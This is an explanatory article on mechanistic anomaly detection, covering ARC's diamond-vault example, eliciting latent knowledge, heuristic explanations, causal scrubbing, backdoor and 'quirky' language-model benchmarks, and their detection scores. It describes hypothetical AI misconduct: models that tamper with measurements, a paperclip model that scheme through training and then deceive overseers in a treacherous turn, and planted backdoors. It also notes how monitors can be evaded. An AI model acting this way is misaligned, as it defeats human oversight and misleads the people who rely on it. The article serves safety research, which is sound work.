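# Defining a mechanistic anomaly: when an AI's output is produced for unusual reasons

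## What "an output produced for unusual reasons" means, and why it is hard to define

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a line of AI safety research that aims to flag when an AI system produces an output for reasons unlike those behind its normal behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, introduced it in 2022. MAD matters most when the output itself looks fine, because a system can reach the expected answer in an unusual way. A MAD method would detect this from the system's internal computation. That requires an account of what a "reason" is for a neural network, and none is generally accepted.

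The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s standard illustration is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model may predict that the diamond will appear in its place because it will be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake and the model has correctly predicted the resulting picture. The predicted video is the same either way. In the ordinary case, the cameras show the diamond because it is still there. Paul Christiano, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), proposed calling this the normal reason and asking whether each new prediction comes about for that reason or a different one.

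Here, a "reason" means a mechanistic explanation of the model's prediction. Christiano wants this explanation to start from the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed) and inputs, and to show why the computation yields such a specific pattern: millions of pixels that form a diamond, several cameras that agree from different angles, and an object that does not change from frame to frame. He sets aside what he calls the teleological explanation, which is that engineers trained the model to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay put.

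Suppose the explanation is that the model simulates light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, this explanation no longer applies, because the image persists only because the thief carefully copied the diamond's appearance. It also fails if the thief feeds the cameras a false picture, because then no light from the diamond reaches them. Christiano argues that the normal explanation fails even if the replica is perfect down to the position of each atom. Atoms usually keep their arrangement because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the arrangement as it was. He also argues that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it seems plausible to define that action as "not stealing the diamond", though this definition depends heavily on what "reason" means.

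### From latent knowledge to reasons

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for ARC, introduced the vault to illustrate a broader problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It imagines an AI that guards the vault by searching over sequences of actions and carrying out one whose predicted video looks good to humans. Many of these sequences are too complicated for humans to follow, so a plan that fools the camera can score as well as a plan that stops the thief. Yet a model that correctly predicts what a fooled camera will show must in some sense "know" that the camera has been fooled. ELK is the problem of getting the model to report such facts. The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions, and train it on cases where humans are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training.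 A "direct translator" puts the model's own picture of the situation into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when that person would be wrong, which is when humans need the reporter to tell them what the model knows.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training with causal diagrams and prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The proof assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions and that the training method has no preference among equally capable models. Such training *may* then produce a model that simulates the evaluator, so a method that favours honest models escapes the result.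 If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable model is a simulator. The paper also assumes that humans and the model divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier. Even then, answers alone do not show whether a model is honest or simulating the evaluator, which is a fair reason to look at how it arrives at them.

An appendix to the 2021 report contained a proposal of that sort, to examine the "reasons" for consistency. A reporter's answers should be consistent with each other: if the diamond is in the room at minute ten, it is probably there at minute eleven. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the model's internal picture has that structure, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a coherent story. Tracing why the answers are consistent might therefore distinguish the reporters. Christiano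 and colleagues said this was probably the approach that excited them most, but admitted that they had no good answer to the question "what are reasons?"

Over the following year ARC shifted almost entirely to this approach, and the object of study changed on the way. The 2021 version looked for the reason behind the reporter's consistency. The 2022 version drops the reporter and goes to the regularity in the model's own predictions, asks what explains it on cases free of tampering, and tests whether the same explanation covers a new case. Put like that, the problem no longer has much to do with vaults or with asking questions, and it applies to any model that has a normal way of doing something. (ARC's own reliance on MAD has since loosened: Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as an optional ingredient of the plan.)

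### The task

Christiano states the general problem in terms of a function f that turns each input into a number, such as a score for how safe the diamond will appear. On the training set, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x′, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation f(x′) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the training set, and how much comes from new ones.

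Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, recast this as a task on which researchers can run experiments. It has three components:

- a function, in practice usually a neural network, whose anomalies one wants to detect;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the function's behaviour is normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of which the detector should classify as normal or anomalous.

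Whoever builds the detector has the function and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have untrusted inputs, but no labels showing which of these are anomalous. With labels, they could use ordinary supervised learning to train a classifier on normal and anomalous examples. Without them, they know what is normal on the trusted set but must decide for themselves what counts as a departure from it.

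Two cases motivate the work. In measurement tampering, an AI creates observations that look good while the reality behind them is bad, as in the vault. In a treacherous turn, an AI performs well during training for strategic reasons, then acts against its overseers once it can win. Christiano describes a video-predicting model that wants as many paperclips as possible. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. In deployment it gives deliberately false answers to help a robot rebellion. The model uses the same knowledge of the world in both phases, but the hope is that its answers vary for different reasons: with its beliefs about the video in training, while the decision to be honest stays fixed, and with its strategy in deployment. For Jenner and colleagues, the sign of an anomaly is the model's belief that a takeover would now succeed, which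 it never held in training.

These cases feel clear, and the field has mostly had to rely on intuition to identify them. Jenner and colleagues write that no generally accepted formal definition of "anomalous mechanisms" exists and that finding one is "arguably the biggest part of the problem". They say that what should count as an anomaly rests on "intuitive judgments". An exchange under their post describes a case that is hard to judge by intuition. A reader suggested attacking a language model with an optimised string of text that makes it answer "170" to any sum. The output is then clearly produced for unusual reasons, since the answer no longer depends on the question. But if the correct answer happens to be 170, the model might have done the arithmetic, followed the string, or done some of each. The reply in the thread conceded that in such cases it may be hard to know how far the anomalous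 mechanism is present.

### Four definitions that do not work

An anomalous output can't be defined simply as one produced from an unusual input, though plenty of existing software detects unusual inputs. Christiano points out that a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier. For example, a power cut that leaves the vault nearly dark makes for strange video, but the model may still predict it using its usual simulation of light and atoms. A treacherous turn, however, might need only an ordinary request that happens to lead the model to infer that nobody is checking.

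Whether an output looks unusual is a poor test of whether it was produced for unusual reasons. Tampering succeeds exactly to the extent that the output looks normal. An unusual output can also have ordinary causes. If a model predicts video of a diamond on a pedestal, and an earthquake is about to shake the diamond off, a good model will use everyday physics to predict a video unlike any in its training set. In a more ordinary case, a language model writing a story can give a character the same wrong answer to a factual question either because the model lacks the right answer or because it is portraying the character as ignorant.

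Another option is to look inside the network at its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. A simple detector of this type fits a probability distribution to the activations on trusted inputs and flags any new input whose activations fall far outside it. This may well be a decent detector, but it is a poor definition, because activations reflect what the input contains as well as how the network handles it. A diamond of an unfamiliar cut in the vault will give some activations unfamiliar values, even though the model treats it like any other diamond. The definition could also miss the paperclip model's treachery. Christiano expects its honest and treacherous behaviour to involve the same parts of the network, and each part might stay within its normal range while the cause of the answer changes. Jenner and colleagues note that many methods can pinpoint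 what was odd about the activations, such as an unusually large value in one direction. They treat whether that oddity is a bad sign as a separate question, which they hope interpretability research can help answer.

The most precise candidate comes from outside AI safety. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, study how to trace a strange data point back to whatever went wrong. They work with structural causal models, in which every variable has an assignment, a formula that computes it from its causes and some random noise. A mechanistic anomaly, in their definition, *replaces* that assignment. In slightly simplified notation:

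X = (1 − Z) · f(Pa, U) + Z · O

Here Pa stands for the causes of X, U for the noise, and Z for a switch that is almost always 0. When Z is 1, X takes a value O that is unrelated to its causes, instead of the value given by the usual formula f, and the disturbance can spread to everything downstream. A measurement anomaly, by contrast, corrupts only the recorded reading and doesn't change the true value or its effects. Their example is an odd pressure reading in an industrial plant, which may come from a faulty sensor or a real change in the physical process.

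This definition is clear and suits the plant, but it does not carry over to a trained network. If the variables are the activations and the assignments are the network's arithmetic, each activation always follows its usual formula, because the network runs the same weights whether the diamond is in the vault or in the thief's pocket. Z is therefore always 0, and no network has an anomaly on any input under this definition. A thief who tampers with a camera replaces a mechanism in the world, but predicting that tampering does not replace any mechanism in the model.

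Describing the network more coarsely might save the definition. The formula "if the model represents the diamond as safe, it predicts a picture of the diamond, and otherwise an empty pedestal" holds on the trusted set but fails under tampering. A slightly fuller description, with a clause for tampered cameras, holds in both cases. Whether anything has broken therefore depends on which description one chooses, and that choice raises the original problem again. Suhr and colleagues also consider a milder kind of anomaly, in which a different formula g replaces f but still responds to the same causes. They leave it out because rare failures give too little data to estimate g. With a network, the difficulty would be different. There are endless ways to split a single fixed function into an "f" for some inputs and a "g" for the rest, and one would already need to know what a reason is to prefer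 one split over the others.

### Two gliders

Christiano illustrates the difficulty with a toy example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change step by step under fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A small pattern called the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

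The grid measures 100 by 100. One sensor sits at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75), and each reports whether its cell is alive. An agent can send in gliders from the edge. A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting grid and the gliders the agent sends in. In every training example where the far sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the near one, a single glider has travelled from one to the other, which takes it 200 steps. In a new input, two separate gliders happen to hit the two sensors 200 steps apart, as a single glider would.

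All four definitions miss this. The input consists of the usual gliders from the edge, and the sensor readings match the familiar pattern. If the model simulates the grid faithfully, it handles each glider as it handled every earlier one, so its activations need not contain anything new except the combination. The same rules of the game apply at every cell and every step. But with one glider, a single object causes both readings, so the first is good evidence that the second will follow, whereas with two gliders, each reading has its own cause and the interval between them is a coincidence. The difference is in why the readings occur together, which an explanation of each reading on its own can miss.

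A planner that could tell the cases apart would clear the debris between the sensors and send one glider across, while a planner that used only the sensor readings might arrange the coincidence instead. Christiano expects the toy example to be easy as a case of ELK, where training a reporter to make the distinction should work. He thinks it is non-trivial to solve by anomaly detection, with no examples of the coincidence to learn from.

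### What a definition has to do

A satisfactory definition would have to use only the trusted set to distinguish the case with one glider from the case with two, and the case with a real diamond from the case with a tampered camera.

A definition would also have to avoid flagging harmless novelty. Suppose the trusted set contains no thieves, but one later appears and the AI stops him with a defence nobody has seen before, so the diamond is safe for a new reason. Christiano concedes that his approach might rate this defence as anomalous as sensor tampering. Whether any account of reasons can avoid this is disputed.

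The treacherous turn, by contrast, requires a more detailed explanation of the model's output. A model that schemes throughout training has a scheming model's reasons on the trusted set too. The paperclip model chooses the output that best serves its goals both before and after the turn, so under a definition that accepted this as the reason, nothing would change. The explanation must also cover why the model judged honesty to be useful, which should bring in its belief about whether it could win. But more detail also makes a clever new defence more likely to count as an anomaly. A definition needs a principled way to set the level of detail, and neither the trusted set nor the task statement supplies one.

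Finally, the definition cannot depend on human understanding. MAD differs in this respect from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms what the parts of a network do. The concepts inside a very capable model may have no human names, and a thief's method may rest on technology that no overseer has heard of. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues had already agreed to accept "it just happened by chance" as an account of the alien case, provided the overseers learn that it is not the normal one. But their examples still depend on what a human expects. If tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks him for a random number, ELK need not report it, because nobody had a story about why he would say 7. If the machines make him say "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, it would be plainly wrong to report that he learned the answer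 in school. MAD has no such story to work from, only the trusted inputs and the network, so people can convey what they consider normal to the detector only through their choice of those inputs.

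## Defining a reason by a formal explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace the intuitive word "reason" with a formal object, an explanation, which a computer could find and check without any person understanding it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for the behaviours that matter, and checking whether a particular output is "because of" a given explanation. ARC considered finding explanations the main technical risk. The first and third parts are the ones that matter for defining a mechanistic anomaly.

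### Explanations as revisable guesses

A proof that a large network's weights make it predict a stable diamond would have to rule out every odd interaction among billions of numbers, and nobody expects to find one. ARC is looking for something weaker, modelled on the reasoned guesses mathematicians make about questions they cannot settle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies guesses of this kind, called heuristic arguments. The default is to treat two quantities as independent, so that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], when nothing is known about how they are related, and to revise the estimate when someone points out a link.

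We can estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13, by assuming that x and x + 2 are independent. Near 10,000, roughly one number in ten is prime, so the chance that both are prime is about 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, and the range from 10,000 to 10,100 should contain about one such pair. It contains four, a difference that chance could explain. The same argument gives the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1, but noticing that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even completely overturns that estimate. For x and x + 2, the known corrections are smaller and raise the estimate by about 30%.

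A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that reasons like this systematically. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments. Unlike a proof checker, it gives an answer even when there is no proof, and later arguments can change that answer. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. One is that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, which rules out some simple candidates. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and are too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. An estimator that takes the midpoint between the proven bounds gives 1/2 to each of the four possible combinations of values. These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the combinations must hold.

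In 2022 Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

For a neural network, an explanation is the argument that moves the estimate of its behavior from the default to what it actually does. Suppose that each of two cameras shows the diamond in 90% of a model's predictions on the trusted set. If the cameras were independent, both would show it in 81% of predictions, but they always agree, so both show it in 90%. The explanation has to account for the extra nine percentage points by identifying a link in the model's computation, such as a single internal variable for the diamond's position that the model uses to produce both pictures. The example of the two gliders needed the same kind of explanation.

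### How much of one output an explanation covers

An explanation of averages does not yet say anything about a single case. For that, Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center divides the deviation f(x′) − E[f] among the explanation's mechanisms. Suppose f averages 10 on the trusted set and gives 16 on the new input x′, a deviation of 6. If the mechanisms behind the ordinary ups and downs of f account for 4 of those 6, they cover two thirds of the deviation, and something else produced the rest. For a set S of mechanisms:

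share(S, x′) = (the part of f(x′) − E[f] that the mechanisms in S produce) / (f(x′) − E[f])

The numerator is the hard part, because two mechanisms in a network may have an effect only in combination, and then there is no obvious way to divide that effect between them. If f were a sum of separate contributions, each mechanism's part would be its own term in the sum. ARC wanted explanations to supply a "nonlinear form of attribution" that would also cover combined effects. In 2022 it was working on the special case in which one can predict how much f varies by tracking covariances (how strongly pairs of values vary together) through the network.

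Christiano explains how to use these shares in a simpler setting, where a behaviour such as "the diamond looks stable on camera" can happen in N separate ways, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. He admits that real explanations will not separate so neatly.

### The decision rule

Nobody has labelled the bad ways for a diamond to look stable. But whoever prepares the trusted set may be confident that, taken together, they make up no more than a small fraction ε of it. Christiano builds the rule on that one number. A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and leaves out others. It is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. The score of a new input is the smallest share of its output that any plausibly good sub-explanation covers:

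score(x′) = the minimum of share(S, x′) over all S that account for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour

A low score means that one could remove the mechanisms behind this output and still explain nearly everything the model normally does. Consider an invented vault in which the diamond looks safe for one of four reasons:

- A: nobody comes near the vault (0.60);
- B: a thief gives up at the outer door (0.30);
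- C: an alarm drives a thief away (0.09);
- D: someone feeds the cameras a false picture (0.01).

| Reasons kept | Total weight | Plausibly good at ε = 0.02 | Plausibly good at ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| A, B, C | 0.99 | yes | yes |
| A, B, D | 0.91 | no | yes |
| A, B | 0.90 | no | yes |
| A, C, D | 0.70 | no | no |
| B, C, D | 0.40 | no | no |

At ε = 0.02, every plausibly good sub-explanation contains A, B and C, so an input due to any of those scores 1. An input due to the false picture scores 0, because the sub-explanation "A, B, C" covers none of it, and the rule flags it. At ε = 0.12, "A, B" also qualifies, so the rule wrongly flags the alarm too, which is harmless. An ε of 0.005 is too small, because only the full explanation qualifies and the rule doesn't flag the false picture.

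The rule's advantage is that no one has to recognise tampering. As long as the bad reasons add up to no more than ε, the set of all the good reasons is itself plausibly good, and it covers no part of an output that a bad reason produced. In this simple setting, tampering therefore scores zero whatever its method, and any mistakes are false alarms.

This depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. Christiano requires it to be like picking terms out of a sum, where each mechanism is kept or dropped as a whole. Dropping the alarm therefore leaves unexplained every case in which an alarm saved the diamond, 9% of the total. If a sub-explanation could instead be any classifier that sorts cases into explained and unexplained, one could accept every case except the new input. That classifier would account for practically the whole trusted set, so it would be plausibly good, yet it would explain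 nothing about the new output. The same could be done for any input, so every input would score zero. Christiano describes the opposite failure, in which free choice of cases means one can always find a plausibly good reason that explains the instance. Either way, the result would reflect the choice of cases rather than how the model works.

Even with whole mechanisms, the rule can flag ordinary inputs. In Christiano's example, ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally important factors drive the behaviour, "perhaps a billion different types of object permanence". When a diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168, a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave that type out, so the rule does not distinguish this case from tampering. The same holds for each of the equally important types, and on a strict reading the rule flags the entire trusted set. Christiano considers such errors mild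 and manageable. One can lower ε, or have the AI propose plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do. But lowering ε requires more confidence that the trusted set is clean.

A deeper difficulty with the example is that the score depends on how finely the explanation divides up the model's workings. If "nobody comes near the vault" is split into 60 kinds of quiet night, each of weight 0.01, then at ε = 0.02 the rule flags every one of them, even though the model and its outputs have not changed. A formal account of explanation would therefore have to specify where one mechanism ends and the next begins. Otherwise, the old problem of choosing a level of detail remains.

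### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, offers a rival account of explanation that researchers can already apply to small networks. It treats an explanation as a hypothesis about which parts of a network carry which information. Such a hypothesis implies that certain internal values are interchangeable, so researchers test it by swapping those values and checking whether the network still performs as well.

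For example, a network might receive three numbers and have to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. One hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing relevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3. If the hypothesis is right, running the network on the first input with A's activation from the second should not make its answer worse. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing each part's activation with one drawn at random from those the hypothesis allows. It then compares average performance with and without the swaps. Redwood tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, and on a two-layer language model that continues repeated patterns.

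The two accounts are closely related. Redwood acknowledges ARC's strong influence and, like ARC, treats explanations as open to revision by later arguments. Christiano wrote in 2022 that causal scrubbing could play the same role in ARC's plan as ARC's own account, and he expected both approaches to face similar difficulties.

A poor hypothesis can still pass the test. Redwood Research concedes that the test "is not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses", because it checks only whether the hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups. Redwood also notes that a very broad hypothesis will be consistent with the model's behaviour, and suggests starting from one and making it more specific step by step. But whoever writes the hypothesis decides what each part represents, and can simply say that a part represents the answer. Suppose the hypothesis is only that one late activation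 in the vault model represents "the cameras will show a diamond". The algorithm then swaps that activation only between inputs with the same answer, and the model still performs well. But the hypothesis doesn't describe how the model reached the answer, and it puts a real diamond and a false picture in the same group. At the extreme, a hypothesis that each part represents the entire input allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score.

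### Where explanation may stop

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that any account of explanation must also allow some facts to go unexplained. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the network contains no deeper reason. But if we may take such regularities as given, we might also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to. That would then explain a scheming model's good behaviour in training without any mention of its scheme.

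Explanations that appeal to goals raise a similar worry. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff have the job of putting it there, and Matolcsi sees no other concise way to explain a world full of agents. But "the AI's goal is a diamond on camera, and the AI is very competent" explains tampering as well as it explains honestly protecting the diamond. Matolcsi never learned which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

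A 2026 reply under the post, apparently Christiano's since its writer has just come back to ARC, gives a firmer answer than ARC had in 2025. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. Only facts about the outside data may be left unexplained, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny set of parameters, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would not leave the second unexplained. This is a reasonable answer to the first worry, but ARC has yet to test it. The reply proposes doing so once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

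### What ARC formalises in 2026

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) technical work now centres on estimating averages. ARC researcher Michael Winer gives his own view of this work in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by late May 2026. The central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" method of estimation does at least as well as running random instances of the network on sample inputs. For simple layered networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics of each layer's values from those of the previous layer.

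Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working idea is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He illustrates it with the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), scoring each +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If you check 1,000 of them and the scores sum to +200, sampling gives an estimated average over all the numbers of 200/1,000, or 0.2. To make a mechanistic estimate, you presume that the unchecked scores cancel out, which gives 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. This caution makes sense for a model that may behave well only on the inputs its overseers see.

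ARC still needs explanations for trained networks, because training gives them structure that random networks lack. The reply to Matolcsi describes a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the computing budget and π is the explanation. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly the same size as the network that improves the answers to typical questions about it. This approach has a clear test of success, whether the estimate beats sampling, but it does not provide a way to divide one output among its causes, which the ε rule needs.

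Winer calls the hope behind MAD sensible enough when stated in English, but writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He cannot say how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set MAD aside for now while it tries to understand why models perform well at all.

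Later in 2026, Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, as most mathematicians and physicists believe of their own subjects. He thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a network means training it. He thinks this is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. If the plan fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

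The idea behind MAD still appears in a footnote to that post. Christiano believes that explaining observable regularities will help to define loss functions (the quantities that training minimises) "in terms of the causes of those regularities". In the vault example, training could then target whatever normally causes the steady picture, rather than the picture itself. He adds that ARC has not developed this idea much recently, because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

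Some of the work might not need such a definition. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a reply that is evidently Christiano's suggests using a good estimator to judge how likely an investigation of the current incident would be to find something horribly wrong. That estimate should spike when an AI begins an attempt to seize control, even though the estimator would never report that the model is "trying" to take over. This fails if the takeover would deceive the investigators too, as a perfect replica of the diamond would. For such cases, the reply relies instead on the causes of patterns in our observations, and treats how to refer to them as philosophical work that ARC still has to do.

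## Letting examples and measurable substitutes stand in for a definition

Some researchers have started experiments without waiting for a formal account of explanation. Jenner and colleagues accept that MAD has no well-defined problem statement, but hope that "a canonical collection of example problems" can partly make up for this. They point out that benchmarks, meaning shared test problems with known answers, have been extremely useful elsewhere in machine learning. Nobody has a formal definition of a dog, yet researchers built programs that recognise dogs in photographs, because people agree on which photographs show one. If researchers could agree on enough cases of normal and anomalous mechanisms, they could compare and improve detectors without first settling what a mechanism is. Jenner and colleagues still think a more precise definition would help, and that theory may eventually supply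 it.

The comparison with photographs is imperfect because anyone can check a photograph's label by looking at the picture, but nobody can look into a large network and read off its reason for an answer. Researchers therefore have to label each example based on how they made it.

### Labels by construction

Backdoors give the cleanest labels, because whoever plants one knows which inputs set it off and can label those outputs anomalous without examining the network. Christiano describes training a model to do some task on clean data while training it to output large numbers on a separate set of "backdoor" inputs. He likes this setting because it contains two clearly different mechanisms, works even in tiny models and makes it easy to tell whether a detector succeeds. To make it harder, he suggests having the defender commit to a detector before an attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor.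 If the defender reliably won, Christiano would take it as meaningful evidence that we can tell mechanisms apart.

He also concedes that a backdoor is much more artificial than the difference between a real diamond and a tampered camera, so he suggests looking for behaviours that ordinary models already produce in more than one way. For example, a model may write that a character screams because it represents her as scared, or because it represents her as excited. The trusted set would contain only screams of fear, and the detector would have to flag the screams of excitement.

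One could create the labels here by writing the stories, with a burglary for fear and a concert for excitement. But these labels are less certain than a backdoor's, because they are correct only if the model reads each story as its writer meant it and if fear and excitement lead to the scream through different mechanisms. A model might only register that the character feels something strongly, in which case both screams have the same cause. Jenner and colleagues think such natural cases might be a better proxy for realistic problems because nobody has inserted the behaviour, but that also means nobody knows for sure which mechanisms are at work.

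### "Quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a question came with an "Alice-like" name (the normal behaviour) and to follow an unreliable rule when it came with a "Bob-like" name (the anomalous behaviour). In the original addition task, for example, Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector learns only from cases with Alice-like names and must then flag those with Bob-like names.

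Their measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous example a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In an earlier version of the task, where the only names were Alice and Bob, the research group EleutherAI averaged 0.95. But a detector could get a perfect score on that version using the name alone.

Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. The trusted set had four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set had twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. With more names, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one. This supports their suspicion that the earlier detectors had partly relied on the name.

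Most of the detectors measured how far a model's activations on a test question lay from its activations on the trusted set. Others used estimates of how much the model's yes-or-no answer would shift if one replaced the activations of one component with their average. Some detectors had only the trusted examples, and the best of these averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Others also had the test examples, without labels, and there the best averages were 0.94 and 0.79. The results by task vary much more, as the AUROC averaged over detectors and the best AUROC show:

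| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
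| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of Llama's low scores are not a fair test of the detectors, because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions about hemispheres, science and implication. But it did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, and the average detector still did no better than guessing, or barely better. The science questions are also flawed, because over 99% of the easy ones have the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones have the answer "false". The best scores overstate what one could achieve in practice, since nobody would know which detector to choose without labels.

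Using several detectors at once may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, so they mostly succeeded and failed together. Detectors based on replaced components were more independent, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results.

If canonical examples are to stand in for a definition, how much results vary between tasks matters more than any average. A collection of arithmetic tasks would suggest that the problem is nearly solved, while a collection of sentiment questions would suggest that these methods hardly work. Without a definition, it is hard to say which collection is more representative.

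### When the anomalous answer is also correct

Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, in which case he and Alice agree. Johnston and colleagues scored these questions separately and found that detection worked about as well on them as on the others. On Mistral, for instance, a standard activation-based detector scored 0.83 where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 where they differ. This is encouraging because tampering also produces outputs that look right.

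It is less clear what the detector has found in those cases. During training, the models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for Bob. A model might therefore work out the true answer for a Bob-like name and then adjust it, or it might use Bob's rule from the start. The label "anomalous" is based on the name in the prompt, so it doesn't show which happened.

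Intuition fails in the same way when the string forces a language model to answer "170" and 170 happens to be correct. The reply under Jenner and colleagues' post adds that wrong answers are more clearly unusual but may also be much easier to detect. So a benchmark limited to cases everyone agrees on could leave out the hard cases people want MAD for. The reply also notes that nobody understands how such strings work, which makes results with them harder to interpret.

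### Trusted examples as the explanation

Another approach replaces the missing definition with something measurable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) treat an output as anomalous when trusted examples fail to account for it. They assume that if two inputs rely on the same mechanisms in the network, small changes to the weights should affect both similarly.

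Their method changes the weights slightly many times, staying close to the trained values. After each change, it records the model's loss (a measure of error) on every trusted example and on the test input. Since nobody has a correct answer for the test input, the loss there measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's own answer. In its simplest form, the score is the average correlation between the two series of losses:

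score(x) = the average, over trusted examples z, of corr(losses on z, losses on x)

A low score indicates an anomaly. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 after three successive changes to the weights. A test input with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 has a correlation of 1 with it, because their losses rise and fall together, even though the test input's are always higher. A second test input has losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.0. The trusted example's losses differ from their mean by −0.1, +0.1 and 0, and the second test input's losses differ from their own mean by +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2. The products of these differences are −0.01, +0.01 and 0, which sum to zero, so the correlation is 0 and the trusted example does not help account for the output.

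Unlike ARC's ε rule, this score does not require dividing the network into separate mechanisms. It also does not use activations, which a model can learn to make look normal while it misbehaves.

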